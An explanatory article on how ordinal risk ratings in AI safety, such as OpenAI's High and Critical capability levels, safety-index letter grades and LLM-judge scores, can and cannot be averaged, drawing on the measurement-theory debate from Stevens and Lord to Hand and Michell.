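# Statistical treatment of ordinal risk ratings in AI safety evaluations

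## Ordered ratings in AI safety and what their numbers mean

An ordinal risk rating places an AI system, a company or a piece of model behaviour in one of several ordered categories. A developer may rate a new model "High" or "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a watchdog may give a company a C for its safety practices. Critical is worse than High, and a B is better than a C, but the labels don't show how large the difference is. Statisticians call a scale ordinal when the order of its categories is known but the distances between them are not. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

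Ordered ratings do not specify the distances between categories, which becomes a problem when someone does arithmetic with them. Averaging a High and a Critical, or fitting a line through a series of grades, requires first giving each category a number. These numbers are called the coding, and the order of the categories requires only that a higher category get a higher number. Two analysts can therefore agree on every rating, choose different codings, and disagree about which of two models is more dangerous on average. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have argued since the 1940s about how much this matters in practice. The problem is awkward for AI ratings because the categories are few and developers wrote many of them to decide which safeguards a model needs, not for averaging.

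### Capability levels

The ratings with the most serious consequences come from the companies that build the models. A developer writes a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, and ties safeguards to each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

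OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed one of these capability thresholds. It starts with automated tests, for which staff set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. It can also ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions in which outside experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the group applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. The group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

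The two named levels, High and Critical, make three categories because most models fall below High. Before April 2025 there were also "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped, saying they had played no part in its decisions. The change is harmless for the company's purposes, but it shows that a label's position in the list means little. An analyst numbering the categories from 1 would have given Critical a 4 before the change and would give it a 3 now, although Critical is no milder than it was.

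Measured quantities hardly enter the definitions. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. "Many" and "hardened" leave the evaluators a good deal of room. The clearest exception is in self-improvement, where one of the two routes to Critical is a stated speed: the system brings about a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. (The other route is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which again has no number attached.)

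The most recent ratings are of OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity after internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it Critical, making it the first model to get that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes working attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 severe flaws made public more recently. Astra did well on these and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI reached the Critical rating by weighing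 all this evidence together rather than by putting the scores through a formula.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model whose predecessor was rated High. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers had used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. They had also used it to help write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. One can add and divide these counts. The rating is much coarser, and because Critical is the top category, a later model that found ten times as many flaws could not be rated higher.

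The categories may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra against the two conditions from 2025.

Other developers have their own ordered levels. Anthropic has a lower and a higher level for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of danger. The digits in CB-1 and CB-2 show order and don't mean that the second level is twice the first. Like OpenAI, both companies rate their own models, and outside reviewers have criticized all three for lacking measured anchors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It recommended that Anthropic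 replace its qualitative capability thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make theirs measurable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites regulatory limits from aviation and nuclear power, which show what a measured anchor would look like. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The British scheme also has ordered categories, with a middle band between the two limits. But its boundaries are probabilities, so a reader can calculate that the upper one is a hundred times the lower, and an analyst who distrusts the categories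 can use the probability instead. An analyst who distrusts a High or Critical rating can usually go back only to a mix of test results and opinions.

### Grades, colours, words and scores

Outside reviewers give companies letter grades. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute recruited seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies in six domains, including risk assessment and existential safety. The institute gave the reviewers evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. They graded against absolute standards rather than on a curve, but no measured quantity sets the boundaries between grades.

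Unlike most raters, the institute publishes its coding. It uses the American grade-point system, in which A counts 4, B 3, C 2, D 1 and F 0, and averages the reviewers' grades. The coding assigns numbers only to these five letters, although the results also include finer grades such as C−, which no company exceeded in existential safety. The institute also reports ranks. Since the previous edition, Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth place and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. These changes don't show that xAI's safety practices deteriorated one and a half times as much as Meta's improved, because a company can lose three places through a tiny change if its neighbours are close, or improve greatly without gaining any.

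Colour bands are common where the reader is an official who has to decide what to look at first. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 advanced AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 fell in neither band. The raters were researchers outside the companies, and they looked at what each tool can do and how it might be misused. The bands show how much attention a tool needs. RAND gives the number of tools in each band and no average colour, so it does not need to assign numbers to the colours. It now plans an online calculator in which the makers of such tools can enter a model's characteristics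 and get a risk self-assessment. The calculator will have to combine several characteristics into one result, so the choice of numbers will matter more than it does when counting the tools in each band.

Developers also describe risk in ordinary words. A system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, may call some risk "very low" or "low". The company's staff choose the phrase after considering test results, safeguards and the model's likely uses together. A reader can tell that "very low" is below "low" but cannot tell how many categories there are unless the company lists all the phrases it might have used. The phrase also doesn't come with a probability, so one reader may reasonably take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million.

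Severity scores from LLM judges look the most like measurements. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs or behaviour against a rubric, a written description of what each score means. Typically it reads the transcript of a conversation or task and returns a number, for example from 1 for harmless to 10 for extremely harmful. The people who write the rubric choose the number of categories and decide what separates a 6 from a 7. The judge then applies the rubric, with any distortions it picked up in training. If the rubric describes a 7 as "serious" and an 8 as "very serious", the scores are no better defined than the phrases in a system card, but they are easy to average because they are recorded as thousands of numbers.

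### What a recoding leaves intact

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of these differences in 1946. He sorted scales into four types (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio) and listed the statistics permissible for each. People have disputed those lists ever since, but the types themselves are easier to accept. Each type is defined by the changes an analyst can make to the numbers without losing or inventing information about the cases.

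| Scale | Changes that leave the information intact | A statement that survives them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different categories different | These two cases belong to the same category | OpenAI's three areas of capability |
| Ordinal | Any increasing recoding | This case ranks above that one | Below High, High, Critical |
| Interval | A shift and a change of unit: *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | This difference is twice that one | Calendar dates |
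| Ratio | A change of unit only: *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* > 0 | This amount is twice that one | Elapsed time |

On a nominal scale, numbers only distinguish categories. For example, OpenAI's capability areas could be numbered 1 for biology, 2 for cybersecurity and 3 for self-improvement, but 7, 3 and 40 would work equally well.

The numbers assigned to High and Critical must also preserve their order. An increasing recoding is any other assignment of numbers that keeps the categories in the same order. Coding the three categories (below High, High and Critical) as 0, 1, 2, as 0, 1, 50 or as −3, 0, 0.1 gives the same information about a model's rating. Merging two categories loses information and is not an increasing recoding. When OpenAI merged "low" and "medium" into a single unnamed region below High, it removed a distinction that no later choice of numbers can restore.

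The dates of the three cyber announcements illustrate an interval scale. Twenty-five days passed between OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical for Astra and its decision that Astra was Critical. Another 65 days passed before the release of GPT-6 Cyber. The second gap is 2.6 times the first, and this ratio stays the same if one counts in hours or uses a calendar that begins in a different year. Both changes replace a date *x* with *ax* + *b*. The shift *b* cancels when one date is subtracted from another, and the factor *a* cancels when one difference is divided by another. The ratio of two dates is meaningless because it depends on where the calendar starts.

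Elapsed time is a ratio scale because it has a true zero. OpenAI's speed criterion for self-improvement relies on this, since one fifth of the time is the same fraction whether time is measured in days or weeks.

An ordinal scale does not support comparisons of the gaps between categories. Whether the step from High to Critical is larger than the step up to High depends on the coding, and the ratings provide no basis for preferring one coding over another. With *k* categories, an analyst has *k* numbers to choose. Two of them, such as those for the lowest and highest categories, set the zero and the unit and do not affect which of two averages is higher. The remaining *k* − 2 determine the relative spacing of the categories. OpenAI's three categories leave one such choice, five letter grades leave three, and a severity score from 1 to 10 leaves eight. An analyst who uses the 1-to-10 scores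 unchanged makes all eight choices by assuming that every step is the same size.

### The same ratings with three different averages

The numbers assigned to ordered categories can change how two models compare. Suppose evaluators rate two models on three tests of dangerous capability, using four categories from 1 (least dangerous) to 4 (most dangerous). Model A gets 1, 1 and 4, and Model B gets 2, 2 and 2. The table gives each model's average under three codings.

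| Numbers given to categories 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average of A | Average of B | More dangerous on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 | 2 | A |
| 1, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2 | 3 | B |

All three codings keep the categories in order, so they are equally faithful to what the evaluators reported. But A and B tie under one coding, A leads by 4 to 2 under another, and B leads by 3 to 2 under the third.

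A little algebra brings out what is going on. Write *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₄ for the numbers given to categories 1, 2 and 4. (Category 3 does not occur in the data, so its number is irrelevant.) The average of A is (2*c*₁ + *c*₄)/3 and the average of B is *c*₂. A comes out higher exactly when

*c*₄ − *c*₂ > 2(*c*₂ − *c*₁),

that is, when the distance from category 2 up to category 4 is more than twice the distance from category 1 up to category 2. Under the first coding the two sides are 2 and 2, hence the tie. Under the second they are 8 and 2, and under the third 1 and 4.

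Any coding can be shifted and rescaled so that the lowest category is 0 and the highest is 1, which simplifies the comparison further. Let *t* be the position of category 2 on this scale. B then averages *t*, and A averages 1/3 regardless of *t*. The three codings put *t* at 1/3, 1/9 and 2/3. Which model is more dangerous on average therefore depends on whether *t* is less or more than 1/3, which the ratings don't determine.

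Changes allowed on an interval scale do not affect how the averages compare. If the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 become 10, 20, 30, 40, or 0, 1, 2, 3, A and B still tie, because multiplying every code by *a* and adding *b* does the same to both averages. Average temperatures can be compared safely for the same reason. A week that was warmer on average in Celsius was also warmer on average in Fahrenheit.

Under every increasing recoding, model A is below model B on two tests and above it on one, and only A has a result in the top category. An evaluator who fears the worst single result will worry more about A, while one who fears moderate ability across all the tests will worry more about B. Whoever chose the codes settled this disagreement about harm beforehand, perhaps without noticing, which is why the average appears to resolve it.

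The example is close to real decisions. If 4 stands for Critical, 2 for High and 1 for anything below High, and the three tests are OpenAI's three areas, then Model A is Critical in one area and below High in the other two, while Model B is High in all three. OpenAI does not average across areas, and its rules do not require it. A model at High in any area needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical in any area also needs them during development. Rules of the form "at this level or above" give the same answer under any recoding that keeps the levels in order, so the company can apply its policy without knowing how far Critical lies above High. That distance matters when someone else uses the same labels to compute a model's average danger or a trend.

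Averaging across tests also assumes that a category means the same thing on each test. OpenAI's requirements give some reason to doubt this. A High rating in cybersecurity requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. If the two ratings are not equivalent, an analyst would have to choose a coding for each area separately, and even more averages would be possible.

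### Order, spacing and meaning

A set of ratings can be flawed in three ways, which people who argue about averages often confuse. The categories may not be properly ordered, they may be ordered but unevenly spaced, or they may be ordered and evenly spaced but measure something other than the property they are named for.

Nobody disputes the conventional order of letter grades, but the order of capability levels is less certain. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are clearly ordered by their consequences, since Critical demands everything that High does and more, but their definitions do not guarantee that order. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and one way for it to be Critical is to enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. A model whose advice only an expert could follow might therefore meet the condition for Critical without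 meeting the one for High. Such a model may never exist, because a system that can guide an expert through new science can probably also explain old science to a beginner, but the order then depends on a guess that these abilities occur together. There is no agreed order between different developers' levels. Anyone who wants to put Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical in biology on one scale has to compare the underlying definitions first, because it is impossible to tell from the names alone whether CB-2 is the higher bar.

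Statements such as "we cannot rule out Critical" are also difficult to code. Developers naturally make them, since OpenAI itself regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and better tools or prompting may reveal more. When a developer assigns a category because it could not exclude a higher level, the 
result is a precautionary rating. Such a rating leaves more than one category open, so it is closer to incomplete data than to a rating halfway between High and Critical. An analyst who coded Astra as 2.5 in early August would have recorded OpenAI's uncertainty as a property of the model.

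Even spacing is a much stronger claim than order, and the definitions give it little support. In self-improvement, High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical is fully automated research. In biology, the step from High to Critical either changes both the person who gets the help and the kind of weapon, or removes the human from the work. These two steps have no common unit, so they can't be compared in size, let alone shown to be equal. Even for letter grades, the long tradition of counting an A as 4 and a B as 3 is not evidence that the two are as far apart in safety as a D and an F.

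Solving the other two problems would still leave the problem of construct validity, which is whether a rating measures what it names. The number of Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found is a count, with a true zero and equal steps, but it may still be a poor measure of the danger the model poses, which also depends on who can use the model and how fast defenders repair the flaws. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that developers use capability levels as a stand-in for risk without stating the likelihood or severity of harm, and so tend to leave out circumstances, such as the threat landscape, that can change the risk while the capability stays the same. The company grades have a similar weakness, because a grade can accurately summarize the evidence and still partly measure government regulation. The Future of Life Institute concedes part of this weakness, writing that the ratings of Z.ai,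 Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies in its index, largely reflect China's regulatory environment and not any safety leadership of their own.

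## The dispute over which statistics ordered data allow

The rules about which statistics suit which scale grew out of a committee's disagreement over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed the committee of physical scientists and psychologists in 1932, and after seven years of debate they were still divided. Much of the argument concerned a scale of loudness that S. S. Stevens had helped create. One member held that a law about the strength of sensations is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add one sensation to another.

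Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied with a looser definition that counted any assignment of numerals to objects or events by a rule as measurement. He then limited which statistics an analyst may use with each of his four types of scale. He permitted a statistic only if it is invariant, meaning that it still picks out the same thing after any recoding the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any recoding that preserves order.

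Suppose three cases are rated 1, 2 and 3. The case rated 2 is at both the median and the mean. If the top code changes from 3 to 10, that case is still at the median, but the mean rises to 4.3. Stevens therefore allowed medians and percentiles on ordinal scales and reserved means and standard deviations for interval and ratio scales. He was stricter than many who later cited him and also reserved rank-order correlation for interval scales, because it treats successive ranks as equally far apart.

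Stevens softened the rule almost as soon as he had stated it. Most of the scales that psychologists used "widely and effectively" were ordinal, he wrote, and the forbidden means and standard deviations had a "pragmatic sanction" because they often led to fruitful results. He thought that outlawing them would probably serve no good purpose. His advice was to proceed cautiously, since a mean computed on an ordinal scale is in error to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal. (That wording assumes that the steps have true sizes which the codes can miss, an assumption that other psychologists later attacked.)

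Textbook authors dropped most of the caution attached to the rule. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) describes charts, often printed inside a book's back cover, that students used to look up the "appropriate" test for their type of scale. Some statistical software would not run an analysis until the user had declared a scale type that permitted it. Much of the later dispute was over this stricter version of the rule.

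### The professor and the football numbers

The most famous attack came from Frederic Lord, a specialist in educational testing. He had already defended his field in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952), a memorandum against what he called a popular "libel" on test scores and their statistical treatment. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), he made the case with a comic story about the numbers on football players' shirts, which Stevens had used as an example of a nominal scale. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) retell the story in detail in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*.

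A professor secretly loves to compute the means and standard deviations of his students' grades. He knows that the grades are only ordinal, and he feels so guilty that he retires early. As a leaving present, the university gives him a vending machine and a hundred quadrillion two-digit cloth numbers to sell to its football teams. He takes an inventory, shuffles the numbers and loads the machine. The second-year team buys its numbers before the first-year team. A few days later, the first-years complain that the second-years are laughing at them for having such low numbers.

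The professor can't tell whether this is bad luck or foul play, so he asks a statistician. The statistician finds the difference between the mean of the first-years' numbers and the mean of the whole stock, then divides it by its standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's mean and the mean of the stock. The stock doesn't follow a normal distribution, so he uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation. It says that the chance of landing *k* or more standard errors from the mean is at most 1/*k*².

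In an invented example, every number from 00 to 99 is equally common, so the stock has a mean of 49.5 and a standard deviation of 28.9. The mean of 1,600 random draws then has a standard error of 28.9/√1600, or about 0.72. A sample mean of 42.3 would be ten standard errors below the stock's mean, and random drawing would produce a gap that large at most 1% of the time.

In the story the probability is also very small. The professor objects that nobody may average football numbers, because they are only names. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and invites him to draw more samples. The professor draws many and finds only two with a mean as low as the first-years'. He concludes that someone tampered with the machine, replaces the team's numbers, and comes out of retirement.

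Lord was right about the calculation. It needs a fixed stock of numbers and a claim that the draws were random, and it would come out the same if the numbers were weights, prices or names. If the professor had replaced every number with another according to a fixed secret table before loading the machine, a machine that drew at random would still set off a false alarm no more often than Chebyshev's inequality allows. But the first-year team's relabelled numbers might have an ordinary mean, and then the test would miss the tampering. Relabelling can therefore change which kinds of tampering the test detects, even though the probability bound remains correct.

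Zand Scholten and Borsboom dispute that the story refutes Stevens. If Stevens is right and the football numbers are nominal, the test should produce nonsense. It produced a sensible conclusion, so readers inferred that Stevens was wrong. The same result could equally mean that the numbers were not nominal for the purpose at hand, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that this is what happened. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician used them to draw a conclusion about the machine, not about the players.

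They then argue that the numbers measure the machine's bias toward low numbers, which comes in degrees and is what the first-years complained about. The numbers don't measure tampering in general, because if the second-years had removed all the numbers from 01 to 30 and from 70 to 99, the mean would hardly have moved and the test would have found nothing. Zand Scholten and Borsboom show that this bias has more structure than an order. If two machines with means of 40 and 50 are combined by drawing from each in turn, the combination has a mean of 45, much as equal amounts of cool and warm water mix to a temperature halfway between. From this operation they derive an interval scale of bias, using a theorem from the theory of measurement. The statistician therefore averaged numbers that measured the property he cared about on an interval scale, which Stevens allows.

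Their first step is enough to show that the story fails as a counterexample. The interval scale is less secure because it depends on choosing the mean as the measure of bias. Someone who measured bias by the share of numbers below 20 could use the same mixing operation to obtain another interval scale and rank two machines in the opposite order. Still, the choice is explicit, and the complaint about low numbers gives some reason for it.

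Lord seems to have intended a weaker claim than the one his followers drew from his work. In a 1954 reply to critics, he wrote that an analyst who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a merely ordinal property, meaning a conclusion that doesn't depend on the scale used, should use nonparametric statistics, which typically rely only on the order of the data. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found that other authors had cited this reply only three times by 2009, while nearly everyone in the debate had cited the football story.

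### When a statement is meaningful

Taken literally, Stevens's rule requires an invariance that almost no statistic has. The mean height of a class changes when one switches from inches to centimetres, and so does the median. *Measurement and statistics* (1965) traced much of the criticism of Stevens to this sort of unclarity in his position. Even his supporters had to repair the flaw, and the repair came from representational measurement theory, which treats measurement as a mapping from things to numbers. In *Theory of Measurement*, Luce and Suppes (1974) describe the field's aim as understanding "which qualitative relationships lead to numerical assignments" that reflect their structure.

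The theory begins with relations that people can observe without numbers. In the standard example, they lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to find a third rod that matches the pair. Numbers represent the rods if longer rods get larger numbers and the number for a joined pair is the sum of the numbers for its two rods. All assignments that meet these conditions differ only in their unit, such as feet or metres, which makes length a ratio scale. If people could observe only which rod is longer, any recoding of the numbers that preserves their order would represent the rods equally well, and the scale would be ordinal.

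Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes introduced the question of meaningfulness into this framework in 1963, and David Krantz and colleagues developed the theory at length in *Foundations of Measurement* from 1971. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, gives the resulting definition. A statement is empirically meaningful relative to a scale if and only if no permitted change of the numbers alters its truth or falsity. The test applies to claims, so a statistic such as the mean can appear in both meaningful and meaningless ones.

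Two claims can use the same statistic, data and scale type but differ in whether they remain true when the units change. If Monday was warmer on average than Tuesday in Celsius, it was also warmer in Fahrenheit. But the claim that Monday's mean plus Tuesday's mean equals Wednesday's mean can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit. Means of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius satisfy it, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 86, and 50 plus 68 is 118.

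The definition gives different results for the statements "the mean rating rose" and "the median rating rose". Suppose raters use four ordered categories to rate five cases each year, giving ratings of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 in the first year and 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 in the second.

| Numbers given to the four categories | Mean, year one | Mean, year two | Median, year one | Median, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
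| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 8, 9, 10 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8 | 9 |

The mean rises under one coding and falls under the other, so "the mean rating rose" is not meaningful on an ordinal scale. The median rises under both, and under any other coding that keeps the categories in order, because the middle case is in category 2 in the first year and category 3 in the second.

The median can also fail when the number of cases is even, because the usual convention averages the two middle codes. If one group's middle cases are in categories 2 and 3 and another's are in categories 1 and 4, both medians are 2.5 under the first coding, but they are 8.5 and 5 under the second. An analyst can avoid the problem by always taking the lower of the two middle categories. Stevens gave a related warning in 1946, calling it "wholly out of bounds" to calculate percentiles by interpolating within a category.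 Ordinal data also don't support claims about the size of a rise in the median. An analyst can report a rise "from category 2 to category 3", but "up by one point" suggests a distance that nobody has established.

A meaningful statement can still be a poor summary. In the example, the median rose, but two of the five cases in the second year were in the lowest category, compared with none in the first. The definition rules out claims that depend on an arbitrary coding, but analysts still have to use judgment to choose among the remaining claims.

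The ban on comparing means also has exceptions. Hand points out that for particular data the order of two means can stay the same under every increasing recoding, and that one group then stochastically dominates the other. In a comment published with his paper, Mark Davison and Anu Sharma thought that such cases might be reasonably common. For instance, if the scores in two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, one distribution is the other shifted along the scale, and no increasing recoding can reverse the order of their means. They added that this reassurance doesn't extend to analyses that cross two factors and test for an interaction, that is, whether the effect of one factor depends on the other. It is also of limited use for ratings with four categories, because such ratings can't follow a normal distribution.

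### Almost meaningful

In 1980 the psychologist John Gaito revived the strong reading of Lord. He argued that a statistical test makes assumptions about how the numbers are distributed but none about what they measure, so the type of scale has no bearing on the choice of test. James Townsend and F. Gregory Ashby replied in 1984. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom's summary, they argued that an analyst can carry out the computation, but the result does not refer to the empirical world and is therefore irrelevant. Townsend and Ashby also held that meaningfulness is all-or-none.

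Their reply is effective against Gaito, because researchers rarely collect ratings to learn about numerals. A psychologist who reports that one therapy reduces anxiety more than another is making a claim about anxiety. The all-or-none doctrine is harder to defend, and Velleman and Wilkinson made it one of their main targets. They drew on the statistician John Tukey, who had considered instruments with small calibration errors that vary along the scale. Strictly speaking, the readings from such an instrument are not on an interval scale, because a one-unit difference at the bottom is not quite the same as a one-unit difference at the top. But treating them as merely ordinal would discard much of the information they contain, and an analyst could no longer compare how much two groups vary. Tukey argued that all measurement is approximate and that a rule that allows only perfect interval scales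 and bare orders misdescribes most data.

How useful it is to treat a scale as "nearly interval" depends on how good the approximation is. The maker of a balance can check it against standard weights and put a limit on the error. A similar check on a rating scale of mild, moderate and severe would first require defining what the categories are supposed to approximate.

Hand describes a middle course that needs no such standard. In a clinical trial with the categories none, mild, moderate and severe, he suggests fixing the two extremes at 0 and 1 and letting the two middle categories take every position between them that keeps the order. The analyst can then see which conclusions hold everywhere and which hold only in part of the range. In the five-case example, let *s* be the position of category 2 and *t* the position of category 3. The first year's mean is (3*s* + 2*t*)/5 and the second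 year's is (*t* + 2)/5. The mean therefore rises exactly when

3*s* + *t* < 2.

An analyst who knows only the order can't say whether this holds. But one with good grounds for putting category 2 no more than a third of the way up can say that the mean rose, wherever category 3 lies, because 3*s* is then at most 1 and *t* is less than 1. Robert Abelson and Tukey observed in 1959 that people who lack full information about distances usually know more than the order. Hand's procedure lets them use that knowledge if they state it and can defend it.

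### Does the question decide the scale?

Velleman and Wilkinson made the more radical objection that data have no scale type until someone asks a question. In their best example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, which treats the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count, on a ratio scale. One of the two authors, holding ticket 56, saw that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. If he had known how regularly people arrived, he could have used the difference of 70 to estimate how much longer he should have waited.

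Velleman and Wilkinson also found that many statistics can't be classified by scale type. To compute a trimmed mean, an analyst discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With no trimming, the result is the ordinary mean, which Stevens reserved for interval data. With nearly everything trimmed, it is the median, which he allowed for ordinal data. The required scale doesn't obviously change at any point between the two. Velleman and Wilkinson concluded that analysts should start from their questions and their knowledge of the subject and be open to any pattern. But they also wrote that once an analyst has reached a conclusion, it is right to check whether the data could plausibly support the kind of scale that the conclusion requires.

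Hand shared their interest in the question but rejected their account of scale type. He argued that scale type comes from the relations among the things measured. A question may use only some of those relations, as when someone asks only which of two sticks is longer, but that doesn't make length an ordinal scale. A question also can't add relations that aren't there. He feared that if the analyst's purpose could determine the scale type, anyone who wanted to compare means would declare the data suitable.

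The raffle fits Hand's account at least as well. The guest could infer a count of guests from her ticket because the organizers began at 1 and gave each arrival the next number. If they had torn tickets from a shuffled pile, she could have asked the same question but learned nothing about attendance from her number. Her question selected one of several relations that the numbering procedure had already built into the tickets. No comparable procedure has been applied to the distances between ordered categories, so asking about those distances can't make the codes informative about them.

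A vague question can cause trouble even with physical measurements. The psychologist Norman Anderson noted in 1961 that recording the same process as a duration or as a speed can lead to different results. Suppose two drivers in one group complete a 60-kilometre route in 1 hour and 4 hours, while two drivers in another group take 2 hours each. The first group takes longer on average (2.5 hours against 2) but is also faster on average (37.5 kilometres per hour against 30). Hand replies that speed and duration are different attributes, so there is no contradiction as long as the researcher wants to know about one of them. A researcher who regards both as signs of something else, such as driving skill, has only ordinal information about it, because speed and duration agree only on the order of individual drivers.

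The problem disappears under operationalism, the view that an attribute is defined by the procedure that measures it. Hand imagines ranking ten reference rocks by which scratches which, numbering them from 1 to 10, and giving each new rock the number of the softest reference rock that can scratch it. Under the representational theory, averaging these numbers makes no sense, because another increasing set would record the scratching just as well. An operationalist may average them, because "hardness" now means the number that this procedure yields, and anyone with the same ten rocks can repeat the result and predict the average for another batch.

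With this freedom, the conclusion covers only the procedure. Reinhard Niederée, a critic whom Hand quotes, said that this approach suits bureaucrats who want plausible decision rules but usually begs the question in science. Hand partly defends the bureaucrats, since shared conventions let people discuss a thing at all. An average score can be useful in this way if everyone keeps the same procedure and coding, and if nobody later treats the score as a measured amount of what the procedure was only supposed to indicate.

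### Michell's challenge to psychology

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks that Stevens had already gone wrong in his definition of measurement. Michell defends the classical view, on which measuring means estimating the ratio between an amount of an attribute and a unit of it, as in "this table is 1.8 metres long". Only a quantitative attribute has such ratios, and its values must be both ordered and additive. The claim that an attribute meets these conditions is a scientific hypothesis that could be false. In his comment on Hand's paper, Michell calls assigning numbers to an ordering merely "numerical coding", and he classes the numbers from rating scales as "opportunistic numeralization".

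In work from the 1990s, Michell accused psychologists of assuming that abilities and attitudes are quantities without ever testing that hypothesis. Stevens's broad definition of measurement let them call the resulting numbers measurements without doing so. Michell's criticism goes further than the usual worry about ordinal data. Stevens warned that the steps between categories may be unequal, which implies that they have sizes. If Michell is right, some attributes may have an order but no distances. One person could be more anxious than another without there being any amount by which she is more anxious. A better questionnaire or a larger sample could not then reveal the spacing, and a mean would have no true value to estimate.

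Michell's standard is demanding, but indirect evidence can meet it. Scientists regard temperature as quantitative on such evidence, even though joining two bodies at 20 degrees doesn't produce one at 40. In the 1960s Duncan Luce and Tukey developed the theory of conjoint measurement, which showed how such evidence could come from order alone. Suppose that an outcome depends on two factors and that an observer can only rank the outcomes. If the rankings meet certain conditions, which amount roughly to the two factors not interacting, the factors can be assigned numbers so that each outcome is the sum of its two parts. These numbers form an interval scale. Because the rankings can also violate the conditions, they can be used to test the hypothesis that the factors and the outcome are quantitative.

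Zand Scholten and Borsboom concede that researchers can almost never firmly establish a scale's type, but object that requiring them to do so in advance would halt psychological research. They ask researchers instead to commit to a scale type, give plausible arguments for it, and use statistics consistent with it. This rule is workable, but its value depends on how good the arguments are. Michell's criticism puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats an average as an amount of something, and the long habit of computing such averages doesn't meet that burden. The criticism doesn't prove that any particular average is misleading.

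### From the numbers to the property

Eventually, people on different sides of the dispute drew much the same distinction. Hand thought the controversy came mainly from confusing what one needs to calculate a statistic with what one needs to interpret it. Michell thought the concept of "meaningfulness" was redundant and the issue was simply whether a conclusion follows from the data. On his account, any statistical procedure is permissible if the conclusion is valid, whether that conclusion concerns the things rated or only the numbers assigned to them. Zand Scholten and Borsboom likewise proposed that psychologists ask whether an inference is valid instead of whether a test is admissible.

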